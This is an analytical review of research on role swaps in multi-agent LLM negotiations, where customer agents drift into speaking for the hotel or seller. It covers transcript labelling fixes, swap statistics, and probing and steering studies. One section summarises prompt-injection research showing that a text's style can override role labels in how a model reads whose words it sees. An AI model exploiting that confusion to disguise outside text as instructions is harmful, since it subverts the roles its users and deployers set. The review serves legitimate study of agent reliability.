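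Luo and Laban also report that the judge agreed with the annotators on 86% of the original conversations, with a precision of 97.4% and a recall of 86.1%. These three figures are consistent only if about 86% of the conversations contained a swap. The average swap rate across the nine combinations is 38%, so the figures probably come from a sample with an unusually high share of swaps.

### Models released in 2026

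There seems to be no published swap rate for any model released in 2026. Luo and Laban's paper dates from April 2026, but the models in it are older. The models playing customers in the sales study date from 2025 or earlier.

Some newer studies measure things that are easy to mistake for role swaps. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents running on models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash bargained over a bike, among other things. Agents misunderstood their counterparty in 0.8% of conversations when they worked alone and in 3.0 to 7.3% when they also had a simulated user to talk to. These figures aren't swap rates, because an agent can misunderstand an offer without taking the other side's part.

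For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, experts checked the language model that played the customer and found serious errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. But they counted an error as serious only if it could stop a correct agent from completing the task, and most of the swaps in the hotel and car-sale transcripts would not have met that standard. For speech models, *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) measures role adherence and describes one model, PersonaPlex, as slow to get into its role, which is different from taking the other party's role.

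*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several recent papers in which models playing a human user wrote long, polite, explanatory messages, as an assistant would. This suggests that newer models still have trouble playing the customer, but a model that writes long-winded messages as the customer may never start acting as the seller.

The negotiations that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2026 would be a good place to look for swaps, because each model played both buyer and seller. GLM 5.1 closed every possible deal as a buyer but only 90.2% as a seller, and Claude Opus 4.7 closed 99.8% as a buyer and 96.5% as a seller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sellers held out for more and sometimes walked away from offers they would have taken as buyers. This difference in bargaining doesn't show how often the models speak for the wrong side, and the rates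 for current models will remain unknown until someone checks such transcripts for swaps.

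## How a model tells which speaker it is

Luo and Laban changed only how the program presented earlier messages to each agent, and their annotators found no more role swaps. A short hotel negotiation shows why this change could matter so much. The customer agent asks for a king room, the hotel agent offers Room 103 at $150, the customer agent asks for $135, and the hotel agent comes down to $145. It is now the customer agent's turn.

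### One exchange, two sets of labels

The program should send these four messages to the two models with the following speaker labels.

| Message | Customer agent's transcript | Hotel agent's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for a king room | assistant | user |
| 2. Offer of Room 103 at $150 | user | assistant |
| 3. Request for $135 | assistant | user |
| 4. Offer of $145 | user | assistant |

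The columns are opposites because "assistant" marks the model's own messages in each. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the user label as marking outside text that needs a response, and the assistant label as marking the model's own output, which the model should trust and continue. The paper adds that past assistant text sets the model's future persona.

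Suppose a programmer keeps only one list of messages, labelled as in the right-hand column, and sends it to both agents. This works for the hotel agent. But in the list the customer agent's model receives, the assistant offered Room 103 and then lowered the price, while a user asked for a room and a discount. When the program opens a new assistant message, the natural continuation is another message from the hotel, such as "I can hold Room 103 for you at $145. Shall I book it?"

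Here the model still has all the earlier text, and it continues the side of the conversation that the labels mark as its own. Only the system prompt at the top, which assigns it the customer's role, conflicts with those labels.

This mistake is easy to make because the shared list is a complete and accurate record of what was said. The labels are wrong only for the customer agent, so a programmer who tested only the hotel agent would find nothing wrong.

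A programmer could also paste the whole conversation into one user message, with "Customer:" or "Hotel:" in front of each line. The names would be correct, but the format wouldn't mark any of the lines as the model's own. The model would have to infer which lines were its own by matching the names to its system prompt.

### Egocentric Context Projection

Luo and Laban's remedy, Egocentric Context Projection, keeps a single neutral record and derives each agent's labels from it. The procedure has four steps:

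1. Store every message with the name of its true speaker, and without any user or assistant label.
2. When an agent is about to speak, make a copy of the record and replace that agent's name with SELF and its partner's name with PARTNER.
3. Generate the next message from the agent's instructions and the relabelled copy.
4. Add the new message to the record under the agent's true name.

In their notation, message $k$ has a speaker $s_k$ and content $c_k$. For agent $i$, the mapping is

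$$\phi_i(s_k) = \begin{cases} \text{SELF} & \text{if } s_k = i \\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{if } s_k \neq i \end{cases}$$

and the history that agent $i$ reads at turn $t$ is

$$C_t^{(i)} = \big((\phi_i(s_1), c_1), \ldots, (\phi_i(s_t), c_t)\big)$$

The wording and order of the messages stay the same. The hotel's last offer, stored as (hotel, "I can do $145"), becomes (PARTNER, "I can do $145") for the customer agent and (SELF, "I can do $145") for the hotel agent. With an ordinary chat model, SELF would presumably become the assistant label and PARTNER the user label, which gives the two columns of the table above.

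A program that keeps a separate, correctly labelled transcript for each agent would achieve the same thing. But a single record keeps the two versions from diverging and preserves which agent said what for anyone who later checks the conversation.

For conversations with more than two agents, Luo and Laban suggest either a separate label for each partner, PARTNER($j$), or one label, OTHER, for everybody else. With a single OTHER label, a customer agent bargaining with two hotels couldn't tell from the labels which hotel had offered $145. But a chat format with only one user label can't include both PARTNER(1) and PARTNER(2), so the program would have to put the hotels' names in the messages.

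Names in the text protect against role confusion less well than labels do, because a model can write the names itself. In the book market that Nascimento and colleagues built, each agent's history was a running list of messages with their senders' names, and one seller added a line in a buyer's name. Luo and Laban tested their method with only two agents, so its value in a larger market is unknown.

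### What relabelling changed

The experiment compared projection with a baseline called CONCAT, in which the client agent reads a running transcript of the conversation. It used 50 personas, with three conversations per persona, each stopped at 20 messages. The personas, models and speaking order were the same with and without projection.

For CONCAT, the two annotators found swaps in the following shares of conversations.

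| Client's model | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

Each figure is the average of the two annotators' rates. Across all nine combinations, the rates amount to about 170 swaps in 450 conversations. With projection, the annotators found no swaps in any combination.

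The paper leaves unclear whether the annotators read only the relabelled conversations that the LLM judge had flagged. Even if they did, the true rate of swaps was probably close to zero. The judge caught 86% of the swaps that people found in the CONCAT sample. If it did about as well on the relabelled conversations, a true rate of 5% in 150 conversations would have left about six real swaps among the flagged ones. The annotators found none. More seriously, the annotators may have known which conversations had been relabelled. The researchers hid the judge's verdicts from them but don't say whether they also hid the relabelling.

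Projection had a much smaller effect on persona drift. At set points in each conversation, Luo and Laban asked the client agent three questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. They asked in a separate call to the model, with the same instructions and history, so the questions never became part of the conversation. The drift score can range from 0 to 2, and equals half the squared distance between the vectors of the earlier and later answers once both have length one. Projection changed it by these amounts when the same model played both parts:

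| Question | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | −0.024 | −0.036 | −0.032 |
| Coping with stress | −0.042 | −0.031 | −0.032 |
| Motivation | −0.031 | −0.006 | −0.008 |

The largest change is in GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress, a substantial three quarters of a standard deviation. Most of the others are between a quarter and a half. For motivation, DeepSeek's change could easily be due to chance, and Qwen's is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Correct labels therefore seem to affect which side an agent speaks for more than how well it keeps its character.

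The evidence is also weaker than 150 independent conversations per combination would be. Luo and Laban set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero. Three conversations from the same persona may therefore be almost identical, so the number of independent cases may be closer to 50.

### What was wrong with the baseline

The paper doesn't print the labels that CONCAT put on the messages, so it is hard to say exactly what projection fixed. It calls the baseline a "standard role-labeled dialogue prefix", but elsewhere attributes the confusion to a static block of text, or to a shared transcript whose labels don't fit the agent's point of view. One hint is that the component that decides when a conversation should end is instructed to look for thanks in "the last user message", which must mean the client's. If CONCAT used the same labels when it was the client's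 turn, the client agent was in the same position as the customer agent with the wrong transcript.

This explanation fits the case of the client that suggested a budget to its own financial adviser. The adviser had earlier asked what the client wanted to talk about and suggested starting with the basics. Under the adviser's labels, the client's model would read both messages as its own, and the client's worry about its finances as a user's. A budgeting tip would then be an obvious next message.

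The DeepSeek and Qwen clients received their history in the same CONCAT format but kept their role in most conversations, so the wrong labels can't have made swaps inevitable. Perhaps these models gave more weight to the system prompt or inferred their role from the content.

If CONCAT did mislabel the client's messages, the experiment measures the effect of a programming error, which builders can avoid by checking their code. If CONCAT instead used accurate names but no labels like SELF and PARTNER, the result is more worrying, because accurate transcripts led to swaps in up to 82% of conversations. Luo and Laban could have distinguished these possibilities by testing a third format with correct names and no labels, but they report only two formats.

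### Swaps despite correct labels

Shekkizhar and colleagues don't seem to have made this mistake. Each of their agents had its own version of the conversation history. They also print code from a side experiment in which the program periodically reminded an agent of its identity. The code finds the last message labelled "assistant" in the agent's history and adds the agent's identity instruction to it, which makes sense only if the agent's own messages had that label.

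One customer agent in that experiment ended a message with a copy of the reminder, including the words "You are a customer agent." We would expect a model to copy text under the assistant label this way, since it continues the pattern of its own earlier messages. Yet in the same message the agent spoke as the hotel, telling the actual hotel "I've saved your booking details" and asking whether it could help with anything else.

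The code doesn't show which label the hotel's messages had, and it comes from a side experiment rather than the main trials. But customer agents in the main trials sometimes called the hotel "the user" in their reasoning, which suggests that its messages correctly arrived under the user label. If the labels were correct throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped roles in about two thirds of its sales conversations without any mislabelling, so mislabelling can't be the only cause of role swaps. Luo and Laban suggest that training that rewards assistant-like behaviour and agents that reinforce each other's slips are also causes.

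It is unclear why one study found no swaps with correct labels while the other found so many. Some of the difference could come from the models, since the studies have no customer or client model in common. The conversations also differed in style. Luo and Laban told both agents to keep their messages to one to three sentences, and their responder chatted casually as a peer, while the hotel and car agents wrote like customer service staff. This may matter because a model doesn't rely only on labels to tell whose words it is reading.

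### Measuring whose words a model thinks it reads

Ye and colleagues developed a way to measure this in a paper about prompt injection, in which outside text is disguised as an instruction, but their method works on any conversation. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about that property.

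A probe for speaker labels that is trained on ordinary chats could learn to recognise questions and requests without learning anything about the label, because text under the user label also sounds like a user. To rule this out, Ye and colleagues trained their probe on ordinary web text that wasn't written as instructions or chat, using 1,250 passages per model. They put each passage under five labels in turn: system, user, assistant, tool output, and the model's private reasoning. The words were the same under every label, so the probe could only learn how the label itself changes the model's internal numbers.

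For each token $t$, the probe gives a probability for every label. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user label "Userness":

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the list of numbers for that token. They define the scores for the other labels in the same way.

They first tried the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, about growing tomatoes. With correct labels, the model's private reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's replies 5%. This showed that the probe worked on real dialogue, although it had not been trained on any.

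The researchers then removed all the labels. The probe's score for the reasoning passages was still 83%, even though it had learned only the effect of labels. When they put the entire conversation under the user label, the reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The style of the passages affected the model's internal numbers almost as much as the correct label did, and when style and label conflicted, style had the stronger effect.

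The researchers repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b and three other open models, using 200 real conversations between people and assistants. They relabelled the people's messages as tool output, but the messages still scored 76 to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. In one model, the wrong label only reduced the user-text score from 88.2% to 85.2%.

"Style" here includes very small features. In another test, gpt-oss-20b read passages that imitated its own reasoning but were labeled as user text, and these scored 79% as reasoning. Changing "we" and "us" to the third person lowered the score to 75%, replacing "The user", a common opening in this model's reasoning, lowered it to 65%, and turning the clipped fragments into normal sentences lowered it to 42%. Removing all these features together lowered it to 20%. The model's reasoning always starts directly after a label, so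 "The" without a space in front of it made a passage look more like reasoning than " The" did.

Position also matters. The further a token was from the start of the text, the less it scored as part of the system prompt, and inserting system labels later in the text made no difference. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already asked whether models learn to distinguish speakers or only memorise triggers. Ye and colleagues cite this work as showing that training a model to distinguish speakers can teach it to rely on position instead.

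Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might handle labels better. They also limit their claim that style and label have the same internal representation to the parts their probes read, so a model could keep a record of the label that these probes don't detect.

### Why this matters for a buyer

Even when the customer agent's transcript is labeled perfectly, the messages under each label read as if they belong under the other. The hotel's messages are under the user label, but they sound like an assistant's because they are polite and informative and often end by offering to do something. The customer agent's own messages, under the assistant label, contain requests and preferences, which usually come from users.

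If style outweighs the label here too, the model would represent the hotel's offers as assistant text, and so as something like its own past speech. The effect would be much the same as with the wrong transcript, even though the program had labelled everything correctly. Each new message from the hotel would add to the text that seems to come from the model's side.

Nobody has tested this explanation. Ye and colleagues didn't study negotiations, and their probes distinguish users from assistants, not buyers from sellers. They do raise a similar possibility for future research, that an enthusiastic product page, read as tool output, might make the model itself more enthusiastic and lead it to recommend a purchase. Shekkizhar and colleagues say they didn't look inside the open models they tested, but their reading of the reasoning traces is consistent with the explanation. They found that models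 often inferred their role from the conversation rather than from their instructions.

Luo and Laban removed the swaps by relabelling the history, which shouldn't have worked if style always overrode the label. Their responder may have written too casually to sound like an assistant, so its style didn't push the client towards the wrong role and the labels determined which role it took. Or a model's behaviour may depend on the label more than the probe scores suggest. Style also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5 rarely swapped, since it received the same kinds of seller messages as Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the style of those messages is a cause, some models are much less affected by it than others.

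A fairly easy test would be to rewrite the hotel's messages in a terse style, with the same offers and labels, and count how often the customer agent swaps roles. Researchers could also examine the internals of the two Llama models from the sales study, because their weights are public. If the hotel's messages scored higher as assistant text just before a swap than at the same stage of conversations without one, that would support the explanation. If the scores were the same, style might still confuse the model about who is speaking, but it wouldn't explain why some conversations end in a swap and others don't.

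## Why customer agents slip into the seller's part

A hotel agent does much the same work that developers train chat models to do. It answers questions, sets out options, confirms details and offers further help. A customer agent has to do nearly the opposite. It has to pursue a goal of its own, keep its budget private and decide whether an offer is good enough.

Shekkizhar and colleagues think customer agents swap roles because companies tune their models mostly for jobs like booking agent or sales assistant, so the training data contain far more service providers than customers. A model playing a customer then reverts to the service provider's role. They infer this from how people use chatbots and offer no figures for it. They don't regard the habit itself as a fault, since a person talking to a chatbot usually wants it to be accommodating.

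The explanation fits the wording of the swaps. An assistant might end almost any conversation with "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" When the subject is a hotel room, that usual manner sounds like a front desk, so a customer agent could write the line without otherwise taking the hotel's side. The customer agent that included a backup camera for free is harder to explain this way, because giving away a dealer's stock goes beyond politeness.

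Assistant training explains the medical check-ups less well. A patient also receives a service, so GPT-4o should have had trouble playing one too, but it never swapped roles in the check-ups, though it often did in car sales. Perhaps the doctor's authority made the difference, as the researchers suggest. If so, the habit is fairly easy to suppress. Assistant training also doesn't explain why GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely swapped, since OpenAI trained them as assistants too.

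### Many customers, few sellers

In all three sales domains, Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute most of the swaps to the customer agent. The training explanation predicts this, but the comparison is unfair. The researchers chose the three sellers partly because they seldom swapped roles, while the 22 customer configurations included Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that swapped most. Customers could therefore swap more often even if playing a customer were no harder than playing a seller.

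The argument for the design is also partly circular. The researchers cite the higher rate of role confusion among customers as a reason to vary the customers and keep the sellers nearly constant, but they measured that rate in an experiment that already used this design.

The paper describes the models it used as sellers, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as "low-echoing", yet GPT-4o's swap rate as a customer averages 33% across the three sales domains. If "low-echoing" refers to its behaviour as a seller, GPT-4o swapped roles much less often when selling. But the paper gives no swap rates for individual sellers, and the judge may have missed some of the sellers' swaps.

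### The same models in both seats

To separate the role from the model, researchers would have to let each model play both parts against the same partners, with a judge whose instructions describe both kinds of swap equally well. If $p_m$ is the share of conversations in which model $m$ itself swaps roles, the effect of playing the customer is the average difference over $M$ models:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_m^{\text{customer}} - p_m^{\text{seller}}\right)$$

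If $\Delta$ is close to zero, customers swapped more often only because of the models that played them. Testing all 22 configurations this way would be expensive, but the data for a smaller test may already exist. The three seller models also played customers, so nine of the 66 pairings should have the same three models on both sides. With ten runs per pairing in each sales domain, that makes 270 conversations in which someone could count the swaps on each side.

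A positive $\Delta$ wouldn't prove the training explanation, because customers and sellers also have different instructions and tools. A stricter test would have the buyer do the serving. For example, a private individual could offer a used bike to a shop's purchasing desk, which answers questions, explains its terms and confirms the pickup. The seller should now swap parts if models slip into whichever part involves serving, but the buyer should still swap if buying itself causes the confusion.

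Luo and Laban come closest to the first test, since they had three models play both client and responder in every combination. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with another model, roles swapped far more often if GPT-4o-mini was the client. Between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, it mattered less which model was the client.

The reported rates count a swap by either agent, so GPT-4o-mini swapped roles in at most 12% of conversations when it responded to the other two models. With Qwen as the responder, 57% of conversations contained a swap when GPT-4o-mini was the client, compared with 19 to 24% when another model was. GPT-4o-mini therefore probably made most of the swaps in its conversations with Qwen.

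The client may have been reading a history with the responder's labels. If so, it had a disadvantage that the responder didn't, and the difference between the two roles is weak evidence about the effect of training. Relabelling the history removed the swaps even though all three models still had their training as assistants, so that training wasn't enough by itself to cause swaps in short, casual conversations.

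### Models that play users

More evidence about the habit comes from user simulators, which are language models that play the human in a conversation so that developers can test or train an assistant without recruiting people. Like a customer agent, a simulator has to ask for help instead of giving it, and builders guard against the same slip. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether chatbots keep to an assigned role, instructs its simulated users "do not author the assistant's lines".

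*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (September 2026) looks for the habit inside the model. The researchers selected 720 conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 categories. A model (Qwen 3.5 9B in most experiments) wrote two reflections on each conversation, one as the user and one as the assistant. GPT-5 Mini then checked the reflections, and the researchers discarded those that didn't take the assigned point of view.

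For each remaining pair, they recorded the model's internal numbers at one layer, at the first token of each reflection. They subtracted the assistant's numbers from the user's and averaged the differences over all conversations $D$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(h(d, \text{user}) - h(d, \text{assistant})\right)$$

Both reflections are about the same conversation, so the topic should largely cancel out and leave the difference between the two points of view. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that the researchers call the user role vector. It concerns the part the model is playing, unlike the probes that Ye and colleagues built, which estimate whose text a model is reading.

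The researchers compared the user-role direction with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most of the traits pointed the other way, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", but the similarities were modest, and a few traits, such as "patient", leaned towards the user role. This supports the idea that playing a user conflicts with an assistant's training, at least in this model.

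### Pushing a model towards the user

They then added the vector back into the model's internal numbers while it wrote, a technique called steering:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the added vector has 30% of the original vector's magnitude. The model wrote a request for each of 100 tasks without being told to act as a user, and an LLM judge rated how much the requests resembled a real user's on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering at layer 11, one of the most responsive layers, raised the average rating from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

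One of the tasks was to assemble flat-pack furniture. When steered towards the user, the model wrote a short greeting and asked for help. When steered towards the assistant, it still asked for help, but added that the parts should be laid on a clean, flat surface and checked against the diagram, and that the fasteners should be tightened at the end. Its request already contained much of the answer, which is the closest the experiment comes to a role swap.

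Steering changed the model's decisions as well as its style, but not very precisely. The researchers showed the model 735 real conversations and asked it at each turn whether the user would give up. With full steering, it predicted that the user would leave early in 67% of the conversations, up from 48%, but it identified the correct turn no more often (4.4% in both cases). In simulated maths lessons, steering made the model overplay a struggling student. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages, the unsteered model in 39% and the steered model in 57%. Steering also made simulated students follow their individual profiles less closely.

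The vector may also be useful for monitoring. In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the model's activation along it fell over time under all four simulator prompts. Activation was higher in simulations that judges rated as more realistic, with a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length.

The researchers didn't count role swaps, and a user seeking help differs from a buyer with a budget. Someone could steer a customer agent along the vector and record both its role swaps and the prices it gets. Prices matter because a steered agent might keep its role but abandon a good deal or make more mistakes.

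### Asking for the part, or training for it

An easier approach is to tell the simulator to stay in its role. In *ISE*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with a "perspective lock" when generating training conversations for computer-operating agents. It told the simulated user to remain a provider of information rather than a requester. This is an odd way to describe a user, since users normally make the requests, but it presumably stops the simulator from questioning the agent as an assistant would question a user.

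A search of 202,997 simulated user messages for 23 phrases typical of assistants, such as "I'd be happy to", found them in only 40 messages, or 0.02%. This is weak evidence that the lock works, because there was no comparison run without it. Conversations that the simulator didn't mark as complete were also excluded, which may have removed some failures.

The phrase list would also miss many swaps. The paper prints three of its phrases, and none appears in the published excerpts of the hotel, car and battery swaps.

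Another option is to train a model on the human side of real conversations. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to write the person's next message instead of the chatbot's. The larger model, UserLM-8b, predicted human messages in a separate collection far better than ordinary chat models. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for a Llama assistant of the same size.

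In one test of role-keeping, Naous and colleagues put simulated users in a situation close to a role swap. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. If the simulated user offers one, it has taken over the assistant's job. They ran this with 2,000 questions and report that their user models kept the role better than chat models instructed to act as users. This is encouraging for customer agents, but the test covers only one reply, and nobody seems to have tested such a model with a budget and tools in a negotiation with a hotel.

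Their results also complicate the claim that assistant training makes models worse at imitating users. When they trained user models, starting from a base model gave better results than starting from an assistant model. But before any training on human messages, the assistant models predicted those messages better than the base models did, perhaps because they had already learned what a chat looks like.

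In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged user simulators by how well assistants performed after training with them. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages beat the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. An assistant trained with a chat model instructed to play a user won 51%, which is about chance. Using a larger chat model as the simulator did not improve the results, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

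The fine-tuned simulator began as an ordinary chat model, so a model trained as an assistant can still learn the user's part later. Suh and colleagues didn't check whether their simulators swapped roles, but their results suggest that training on human messages matters more than general ability. That could also help explain why making a customer agent reason for longer did so little.

### Why more reasoning helped little

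A model that reasons before it replies should have a chance to notice that it is about to speak for the wrong side. In the sales study, customer agents without reasoning swapped roles in 37.7% of conversations on average. With reasoning, they swapped in 32.7% at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high.

The drop of about five points may have nothing to do with reasoning, because the two averages cover different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are only in the average for non-reasoning models, and o3 is only in the average for reasoning models. When Shekkizhar and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning, they found that reasoning did not meaningfully reduce the rate of role confusion.

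The comparison between effort levels is cleaner because the reasoning models ran at all three. If there were five such models, each average covers about 450 conversations. A real difference of up to six points could have been missed, but a large benefit from extra effort is unlikely.

The reasoning traces suggest that the models did little reasoning about their role. The traces cover scores, preferences and the wording of the reply, but according to the researchers they rarely include a check like "This response sounds like something a seller would say." Such checks may be more common than they appear, because OpenAI and Google normally show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary could leave out a brief check.

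A customer agent may slip into the seller's part even when it names its own role in its reasoning. One trace from o3 includes the words "As a customer agent" and a plan to ask for quotes, and the researchers link it to the message in which o3 wrote a sales proposal for battery cells. But the trace is about steel tubing, actuators and fasteners, so it may come from a different message or even a different conversation. If so, we can learn little from it about why o3 wrote the proposal.

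In one trace from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the customer agent reasoned after a booking, "I've got that offer safely tucked away in my system now." The researchers take this as a sign that the agent saw confirming the booking as its own responsibility. But saving offers was part of the customer agent's job, so the sentence could simply be accurate.

The researchers acknowledge that even a clear trace may not show what caused the reply. It would be more direct to stop the conversation at intervals and ask the agent in a separate call whom it represents, much as Luo and Laban did when they asked about values and stress. If the agent answers "the customer" and then writes as the hotel, it still has access to its role but isn't using it, and a prompt to compare the draft with the role might help. If it answers "the hotel", longer reasoning would probably only make it play the seller more carefully.

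## Conversation length and reminders of the role

A customer agent that swaps roles usually does so late. In the conversations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, the first swap came at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Conversations with a swap lasted 9.6 turns on average, so the agent typically lost its role about two turns before the negotiation ended.

Most models swapped roles at a similar point, on average between turn 6.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and turn 8.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 swapped earlier, around turns 3 and 4 on average. These two models seldom swapped, so their averages come from few cases (probably fewer than a dozen conversations for GPT-4.1), and the judge may have flagged some of those by mistake. If the early swaps are real, they may have a different cause. For example, an agent that took "customer agent" to mean a customer service job would be in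 the wrong role from its first message.

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in simulated chats from the CAMEL project. Role flips were rare in the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole collection. In one conversation with a flip, an accountant agent was supposed to give instructions to an actor agent that was helping with financial reports. In message 9, the accountant said it would enter the expenses itself, and the actor replied, "Next request, please."

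The researchers detected flips by looking for disruptions such as irrelevant apologies and unhelpful praise. An agent has little to apologise for or praise at the start of a conversation, so this method may miss early flips. Flip rates also differed up to tenfold between occupations, and differences in average conversation length didn't explain this.

### How the system prompt could lose influence

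Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its instructions may decay. Before writing each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. In each of these calculations the weights add up to 1. If $S$ is the set of tokens in the system prompt, $C$ the set of tokens in the conversation so far, and $z$ the score the model gives a token, the system prompt's share is

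$$\frac{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j} + \sum_{k \in C} e^{z_k}}$$

Each new message adds terms to the denominator but not to the numerator. If all tokens had the same score, a 500-token prompt would have half the total weight after 500 tokens of conversation and a tenth after 4,500. The many polite messages about rooms and prices would thus take weight away from the customer's instructions.

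Real models don't score all tokens equally, and a model could offset the dilution by giving its instructions higher scores. Some evidence suggests that models don't do this well enough. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li's team proposed attention decay as a cause and devised a fix that guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention. The fix requires access to the model's internals, so people who use closed models like GPT-5 can't apply it.

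Research on coding assistants suggests that length matters less than this explanation implies. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions between people and coding agents. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy, so the questions didn't affect the original session. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant it had the reserved manner of a typical AI assistant and 0 meant it had lost that manner.

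Answers scored lower after the real sessions than after meaningless filler text of the same length, so the content must have mattered as well as the length. The gap was present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through, and shrank slightly afterwards. It also hardly changed when the coding program replaced older messages with a summary to save space, which happened 169 times. If a long history were the main cause, shortening it should have narrowed the gap.

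The average gap was only 0.165 points, and judges from different companies disagreed about its size and even its direction. The drift was also in the manner a model learned in training, not in a role assigned by a system prompt. The coding sessions are therefore only indirect evidence about a customer agent's instructions, but they show that a model's behaviour can shift early and then stay much the same.

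### How small slips could grow

Another explanation is that the agents reinforce each other's role confusion. Suppose a customer agent writes "I've saved that offer for you" to a hotel. In the customer agent's transcript, this sentence has the assistant label, so it becomes an example of how that agent talks. The hotel agent reads it as a message from its customer and carries on without objecting. When the customer agent writes again, its history contains both the slip and a reply that treats it as normal, which makes another slip more likely.

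Luo and Laban argue that a badly constructed history can amplify such feedback, but they didn't measure the feedback. Their relabelling experiment doesn't isolate it either, because correct labels could prevent the first slip as well as stop later slips from building on it.

The timing data can't show whether feedback is an important cause of role swaps, because feedback should mostly affect what happens after the first slip, and Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded only the first message that the judge considered out of role. A direct test would be to take conversations just after a first slip, rewrite that message in role in both agents' transcripts, and continue the original and edited versions many times. If the agents swapped again equally often with and without the original slip, feedback would not be an important cause.

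### Why longer conversations contain more swaps

Both explanations assume that something gets worse as a conversation goes on. But longer conversations would contain more swaps even if nothing got worse, as a simple calculation shows. (This calculation and the argument below about closing a deal are not from the studies.) If an agent has the same independent risk $h$ of swapping at every turn, the chance of at least one swap in $n$ turns is

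$$1 - (1 - h)^n$$

If the risk of a swap were a constant 4% per turn, 18% of five-turn conversations would contain a swap, compared with 34% of ten-turn conversations and 56% of twenty-turn conversations. The agent would be as likely to keep its role at turn 20 as at turn 1.

A constant risk could also explain the CAMEL averages. If the risk per message is small, a conversation's chance of containing a flip is roughly proportional to its length. Conversations with a flip then have an average length of about

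$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of all conversations and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. With an average of 14.4 messages, a standard deviation of about 9 would be enough to produce the reported 20.1. Flips could also make conversations longer, since a task takes more time when neither agent is doing its own job.

The turn at which the first swap occurs is more informative. The table compares ten-turn conversations in which the risk of a swap is constant with ones in which the risk starts only after five turns.

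| | 4% at every turn | None for five turns, then 7.8% at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a swap | 34% | 34% |
| Average turn of the first swap | 5.2 | 7.8 |

If the risk of a first swap were the same at every turn, the average first swap would come no later than the middle of the conversation. The sales agents had at most 12 turns each, so that average could be at most 6.5. The observed average was 7.6, which suggests that the risk rose as the conversation went on. This assumes that the researchers counted each agent's turns separately when they recorded the timing of swaps, as they did for the 12-turn limit.

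Shekkizhar and colleagues also write that swaps became more likely with each turn, but they don't give the risk at each turn. That risk is the number of first swaps at a given turn divided by the number of conversations that had reached that turn without one. The turn recorded for a swap is also less reliable than the judge's verdict on whether a swap occurred, because the human reviewers checked only the verdict. If the judge missed a subtle slip at turn 4 and flagged an obvious one at turn 8, the swap would be recorded four turns late.

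### Late turns are when deals close

If the risk of a role swap rises during a conversation, the cause may be a change in what the agents are doing rather than a weakening of the role. At the start, a customer asks for a room and compares prices, which is hard to do in the seller's voice. At the end, someone has to repeat the details, confirm the booking and say goodbye. Sellers usually do this, and so do assistants when they finish a task.

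Most of the printed sales swaps fit this explanation. The customer agent in the Room 103 case swapped roles when the hotel asked whether to go ahead, and John Smith's agent swapped just after the hotel had confirmed the reservation. The car buyer swapped while settling the final price. Only the agent that wrote a proposal for battery cells swapped when no deal was close.

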